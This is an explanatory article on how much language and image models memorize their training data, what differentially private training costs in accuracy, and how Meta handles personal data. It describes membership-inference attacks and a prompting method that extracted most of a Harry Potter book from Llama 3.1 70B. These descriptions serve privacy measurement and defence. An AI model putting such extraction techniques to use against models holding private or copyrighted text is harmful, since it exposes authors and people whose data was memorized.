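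*Captured by Captions* (2025) criticizes the caption test for counting only objects, which means it would miss other details a model might have memorized, such as where things stood in a photo or a visual pattern. Both déjà vu tests require training a second model, which is impractical for someone examining a released one. Kokhlikyan, Jayaraman and colleagues later removed this requirement by finding simpler ways to estimate what an attacker could guess from general patterns. They found that released open-source models typically memorized less on average than similar models trained on part of the same data.

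### Memorization in bits

Morris and colleagues, from FAIR, Google DeepMind, Cornell and NVIDIA, measured memorization in language models in terms of compression. A model that predicts a text well can help store it in fewer bits. For example, a text that the model gives a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes 10 bits. Suppose a passage takes 200 bits with a reference model that stands in for general knowledge of the language, and 140 with the model under study. The 60-bit difference is unintended memorization, the information the model holds about this particular passage. A correct answer to a simple sum doesn't count as unintended memorization, because the sum takes few bits with either model.

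To measure how much a model can memorize in total, the team trained models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn. A string of 64 tokens, each picked at random from 2,048 possibilities, takes 64 × 11 = 704 bits to store, and knowing other such strings doesn't reduce that number. If a trained model allows the string to be stored in fewer bits, it must have memorized some of the string. As the researchers added strings to the training data, the total number of bits saved rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 per parameter. By this estimate, a model with 500,000 parameters can hold 1.8 million bits, or about 2,560 of these strings.

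The 2026 conference version of *How much can language models memorize?* keeps this estimate. Storing the parameters at higher precision raised it only to 3.83, according to VentureBeat.

With real text, models memorized until they reached this capacity. After that, unintended memorization fell as they relied more on general patterns. The team also fitted a formula that predicts how well a simple loss-based attack detects membership, measured by its F1 score. This score combines the share of training texts the attack finds with the share of the texts it flags that were in the training data. As the dataset grows relative to the model's capacity, the score falls along an S-shaped curve from 1 (perfect) towards 0.5 (random guessing).

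For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the law predicts a score of 0.55 at about 7 training tokens per parameter, or a little over 10 billion tokens. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on almost 1,900 tokens per parameter, about 270 times as many. If the law extends that far, this attack is useless against an average passage in Llama's training data. But the law isn't exact. In a test on a smaller model, it overstated the risk, predicting 0.75 when the attack scored 0.66.

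### How far the reassurance goes

Morris said on X that "training on more data will force models to memorize less per-sample". VentureBeat suggested that the findings might ease concerns about models memorizing copyrighted or sensitive content, and they do for typical text that appears once. But the law describes only the average results of one weak attack, on a dataset from which the team had removed duplicates. LiRA's results on the shopping data show that a better attack can pick out exposed records even where another attack fails on average.

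In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) measured memorization book by book instead of on average. They moved through each book ten characters at a time, gave the model 50 tokens of the text and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as extractable if this probability was at least 0.1%, which is equivalent to giving each correct token a probability of about 87%. In *Great Big Beautiful Life*, a novel published after Llama 3.1's training data ended, only a standard copyright notice and popular quotations came near the threshold.

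About 0.6% of passages randomly sampled from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books, were extractable from Llama 3.1 70B. The rate varied widely between books. Passages that the model would reproduce at least half the time covered 43% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* but 0.12% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the writers who sued Meta over its training data. The model generated almost all of the Harry Potter book when given only its first few words.

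Meta trained Llama 3.1 70B on about ten times as much text as Llama 1 65B, which is nearly the same size, but the extra data didn't protect the Harry Potter book. Passages that could be extracted with a probability of at least 1% covered 25% of the book in the older model and 91% in the newer one. Cooper and colleagues had expected popular books to be more exposed because text from them turns up in many other places. A bigger sample of the web may simply contain more copies of that text. Morris and colleagues removed duplicates, so their results don't cover this case.

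A capacity limit doesn't rule this out either, because a model that can't hold all of its training data can still hold any one book, or everything written about any one person. *The Great Gatsby* has 270,870 characters, or about 2.2 million bits at 8 bits per character. If 3.6 bits per parameter holds for a model with 70 billion parameters, the model has room for more than 110,000 books of that length, even uncompressed. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2025) puts capacity at 2 bits per parameter, counting only facts that a model can recall flexibly, such as the capital of a country. That would still leave room for more than 60,000 books.

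Most private records exist in few copies, like *Sandman Slim* and unlike *Harry Potter*. Memorization is a greater danger to people whose details appear on many pages, such as someone whose address many websites have copied. Differential privacy for single records also protects these people less.

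## What private training costs, and what protects personal data at Meta

Private training takes extra memory and time, and it also makes models less accurate. Researchers at Meta and its partner universities spent several years trying to recover the lost accuracy, first on ImageNet and then on hundreds of millions of images from the web.

### The total amount of noise

Sander, Stock and Sablayrolles (2023), in *TAN Without a Burn*, found that when the noise multiplier σ is above about 2, ε depends on only one combination of σ, the sampling rate q and the number of steps S:

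η² = q²S / (2σ²)

η is a signal-to-noise ratio. One example's pushes on the model can add up in proportion to the number of steps, while the random noise partly cancels and grows only with the square root of that number. η compares the two, and its inverse, 1/η, is the total amount of noise, or TAN.

The link to ε comes from Rényi accounting. Above σ ≈ 2, a step costs close to αq²/(2σ²) at order α, so the whole run costs αη². Mironov's original conversion rule then adds ln(1/δ)/(α − 1). The sum is smallest at α = 1 + √(ln(1/δ))/η, which gives

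ε ≈ η² + 2η√(ln(1/δ))

The team's best ImageNet run used Opacus, with batches of 32,768 out of about 1.28 million images, so q = 0.0256. With 18,000 steps and σ = 2.5, η² is 0.944. At δ = 8 × 10⁻⁷, ln(1/δ) is 14.04, and the formula gives an ε of 0.94 + 7.28, or about 8.2. The accountant's figure was 8.00.

The formula also shows that doubling the batch size and quartering the number of steps leaves ε the same and halves the number of images to process. When the team made that change, accuracy rose from 36.1% to 39.2%.

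Tuning also took a lot of computation. Every choice of learning rate or image cropping needs a trial run, and at a batch size of 16,384 each run took four days on 32 A100 GPUs. If the batch and σ shrink in proportion, the noise in the average gradient stays the same, and the network learns in much the same way. The team therefore ran trials with batches of 128 and σ at about 0.02, which cut the computation 128-fold, to less than a day on one GPU. These trials have practically no privacy, and strictly speaking their privacy loss should count toward ε. Sander and colleagues followed the usual practice of leaving it out, on the assumption that a few settings reveal very little about any one image.

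The previous best accuracy at ε = 8 was 32.4%, or 30.2% when the team reran the method. Sander, Yu and colleagues (2024) report in *Differentially Private Representation Learning via Image Captioning* that ordinary training can reach 88%. Private training therefore lost more than half of the attainable accuracy, even though an ε of 8 guarantees very little privacy in theory. The protection is probably stronger in practice, since the 2024 paper cites experiments in which models with an ε as high as 100 withstood privacy attacks.

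### Learning from web images

More data improves both privacy and accuracy. With the same batch size, doubling the dataset halves q, so training uses each image half as often. On CIFAR-10, going from 25,000 to 50,000 images lowered ε from 13.7 to 7.1 and raised accuracy from 71.1% to 74.0%. But labelling images is expensive, so much bigger datasets are usually unlabelled.

Many methods for learning from unlabelled images don't fit DP-SGD, because their loss compares images within a batch, so no image has its own gradient. *ViP* (Yu, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2023) instead used a masked autoencoder, which hides 75% of an image and trains the network to fill in the missing pixels. Each image's loss depends only on that image, and the network doesn't need batch normalization. Training also worked well despite the noise that DP-SGD adds.

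This kind of training normally takes many passes over the data, and each pass weakens the privacy guarantee. Yu's team therefore started with ordinary training on 1.05 million computer-generated textures, which contain no information about anyone and so didn't affect the guarantee. The team then ran DP-SGD at ε = 8 on 233 million images from LAION-400M, a collection of links to pictures on the web, and calculated ε with Opacus.

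The researchers tested what ViP had learned by freezing it and training one final layer on ImageNet, without privacy. It classified 55.7% of new images correctly, close to the 56.5% of AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012. Training on the textures alone gave 49.8%, so the 233 million real images added only 5.9 points. That gain depended on large batches. With 8,192 images per batch instead of 98,304, accuracy fell to 43.9%, lower than with the textures alone.

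The 55.7% isn't comparable with the 39.2% from *TAN Without a Burn*, because its final layer was trained on ImageNet without privacy protection. When Yu's team also fine-tuned on ImageNet privately, at ε = 8, ViP reached 50.3%. The network pretrained only on textures reached 48.9%, so nearly all of the improvement over 39.2% came from the textures, which have no private content.

Real images contributed more in DP-Cap, ViP's 2024 successor, which learns to write captions for the same 233 million images. A caption describes the main content of a picture, so training uses less of the limited privacy budget on background details. Sander and colleagues also found that captioning works well with very large batches. They used batches of 1.3 million examples, which made the noise in the average gradient almost ten times smaller than in ViP.

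At ε = 8, DP-Cap reached 65.8% on ImageNet, again with a final layer trained without privacy. Private training raised its accuracy by more than 14 points over training on textures alone. A simple implementation would have taken about 61 days on 128 V100 GPUs, but the team cut the computation needed to train its largest model nearly fivefold. The TAN formula stops working at DP-Cap's settings, which include a σ of 0.728. It gives an ε below 4, less than half the accountant's figure.

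### Private language models

Google trained VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters, with differential privacy from the start (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, *VaultGemma*, 2025). Its guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. On release, it was the largest open-weight model trained this way, though it is much smaller than the models that run today's assistants.

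Its training took 100,000 steps of about 518,000 sequences each. This is some 53 trillion tokens, or roughly four passes over the data. Llama 3 8B, which has eight times as many parameters, trained on about 15 trillion tokens.

The team compared VaultGemma with two models trained without privacy: Gemma 3 1B, a newer Google model of similar size, and GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The scores are percentages:

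| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a scene continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (quiz questions) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues put private training about five years behind ordinary training. Some of that gap comes from the older Gemma 2 design and training recipe that VaultGemma used, rather than from privacy.

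Factual knowledge seems to suffer most. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) measured how much of each model's writing was accurate. VaultGemma averaged 43.2% on AI topics, compared with 51.9% for Gemma 3 1B. On science topics, VaultGemma averaged 39.5%, barely above GPT-2's 39.1%. This is to be expected, because clipping and noise suppress information that appears in few sequences, whether it is an obscure fact or a personal secret.

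In return, VaultGemma didn't repeat its training data in Google's tests. Researchers gave it 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checked whether it continued with the next 50, exactly or nearly. They found no matches, though every earlier Gemma model had produced some.

### A floor under the noise

How much further could better engineering go? Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, proved a limit for one pass over shuffled data in M steps, against an attacker who sees every noisy update. At least one of these must hold:

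σ ≥ 1/√(2 ln M)

κ ≥ (1/√8) · (1 − 1/√(4π ln M))

κ measures how far the attacker can get from guessing. An attacker can miss records that were in the data or wrongly flag records that weren't, and for someone who guesses, the two error rates always add up to 1. On a graph of one rate against the other, guessing is a straight line, and κ is the greatest distance between that line and the best attacker's curve.

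With 10,000 steps, the floor for σ is 0.23. If σ is lower, κ is at least 0.32, so the attacker can get both error rates down to 27% and be right 73% of the time. That is the highest accuracy ε = 1 allows, so no accountant could correctly report an ε much smaller than 1 with so little noise.

The minimum noise level is lower than the title suggests. It is somewhat higher for runs with fewer steps, but ViP (σ of about 0.5), VaultGemma (0.61) and the 2023 ImageNet classifier (2.5) all exceeded it. The theorem doesn't directly cover accuracy, so Ertan and van Dijk rely on experiments, in which the minimum noise already made models much less accurate. Their limit also applies to Poisson sampling, with a different constant.

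They attribute the problem to assumptions about the attacker, not to DP-SGD itself. Someone who has only the finished model sees far less than someone who watched every update, and a proof that accounted for this difference could justify a smaller ε for the same noise. Sander and colleagues had raised the same possibility in 2023, but the proofs available then worked only for convex models, which are much simpler than neural networks.

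### One record is not one person

Each of these guarantees covers a single record, which is an image in ViP, an image with its caption in DP-Cap, and a sequence of 1,024 tokens in VaultGemma. VaultGemma's training mix could include the same document up to seven times, and Sinha and colleagues count each copy of a sequence as a separate record. Under the rule for groups of records, the guarantee for seven copies weakens from ε = 2 to ε = 14, with a larger δ. The formal guarantee gives no meaningful protection to someone whose address appears in a thousand sequences.

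A developer could instead treat everything about one person as a single record. This is feasible for an app, where each message or photo belongs to an account. For web data, the developer would have to work out which of billions of pages mention the same person, including pages other people wrote. Yu and colleagues say only that their method can help with sensitive information confined to one or a few training examples.

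Protection is also incomplete when developers use differential privacy only to fine-tune an existing model. Florian Tramèr, Gautam Kamath and Nicholas Carlini object to calling such a model private. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a language model on patient notes at ε = 1. The notes have a strong guarantee, but if the original model memorized someone's phone number from an old forum post, the number is still there. Even though the post was public, its author may not have wanted a chatbot to repeat it. Llama has memorized books from its pretraining data, which shows that the risk is real.

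ViP partly solves the problem because its unprotected first stage trains on synthetic images, which contain nobody's data. This worked for images because a network can learn about edges and shapes from textures. Google avoided the problem with VaultGemma by training it privately from the first step, but built its token vocabulary without privacy.

### How Meta handles personal data

In October 2026 Meta published new terms for business accounts that would have let it use "any content" from websites linked to those accounts, for purposes including training. Publishers and politicians protested. *Meta pulls down controversial terms of service* (Tameez, 2026) reports that Meta removed the word "train" on 16 October, later postponed the terms, and had paused them indefinitely by 5 November. By then courts in Norway and Brazil had issued preliminary injunctions, and the UK's competition regulator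 had opened an investigation. *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20* (Southern, 2026) reports that the older terms still apply and already let Meta crawl advertisers' sites, including for training.

People in the EU and the UK can object to Meta's use of their personal data for AI through a form in its privacy centre. *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object* (Cole, 2026) describes users whose objections Meta approved. Cole, whose accounts are American, tried the form through connections in London and Belgium and got an error message both times. If Meta honours an objection, that person's data stays out of training, which protects it better than differential privacy would at any ε. But differential privacy would also cover people who live elsewhere or never find the form.

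Meta has made privacy a selling point of Muse, its AI assistant. Fried (2026) reports in *Meta needs you to believe it cares about privacy* that each user gets a separate virtual machine, and that Meta was preparing an option that would prevent even the company from seeing the data. But Meta may train its models on conversations with Muse unless users opt out. The planned option would keep data from Meta, but it would not limit what a model memorizes from conversations used in training.

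Differential privacy could limit that. Meta's documented uses of Opacus on Llama are the fine-tuning tests that measured speed and memory. Neither these tests nor the privacy features Meta advertises for Muse show whether it trained any released Llama or Muse model with differential privacy.

In April 2026 Meta announced the Model Capability Initiative, which recorded employees' keystrokes and mouse movements to teach AI models how people use computers. More than 1,800 employees signed a petition against it. In June Meta paused the programme after the recorded data became accessible across the company. The data included private conversations and information about job performance, according to TechSpot's *Meta hits pause on AI training project after employee data became visible* (2026). Meta said it had no indication that employees had improperly accessed any of it.

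Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reported that the programme was still suspended in September and that Meta had not said whether it had trained any models on the data. DP-SGD would not have prevented this leak, because the leak exposed raw data, not a model. It would also have been a poor fit for training on the data unless Meta had counted all of an employee's activity as one record.

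Access controls are meant to prevent leaks of raw data. *PrivacyLib* (Nagabhairava, Roth and colleagues, 2026) describes a library that runs inside the software Meta's systems use to read and process data, where it performs billions of checks a second. Some of its modules block access that breaks a rule, such as using data for a purpose Meta hasn't allowed, while others only record the access. The library also tracks internal AI agents, whose routes to data are harder to predict. It can keep forbidden data out of a training job, but it doesn't limit what a model memorizes from data the job is allowed to read.
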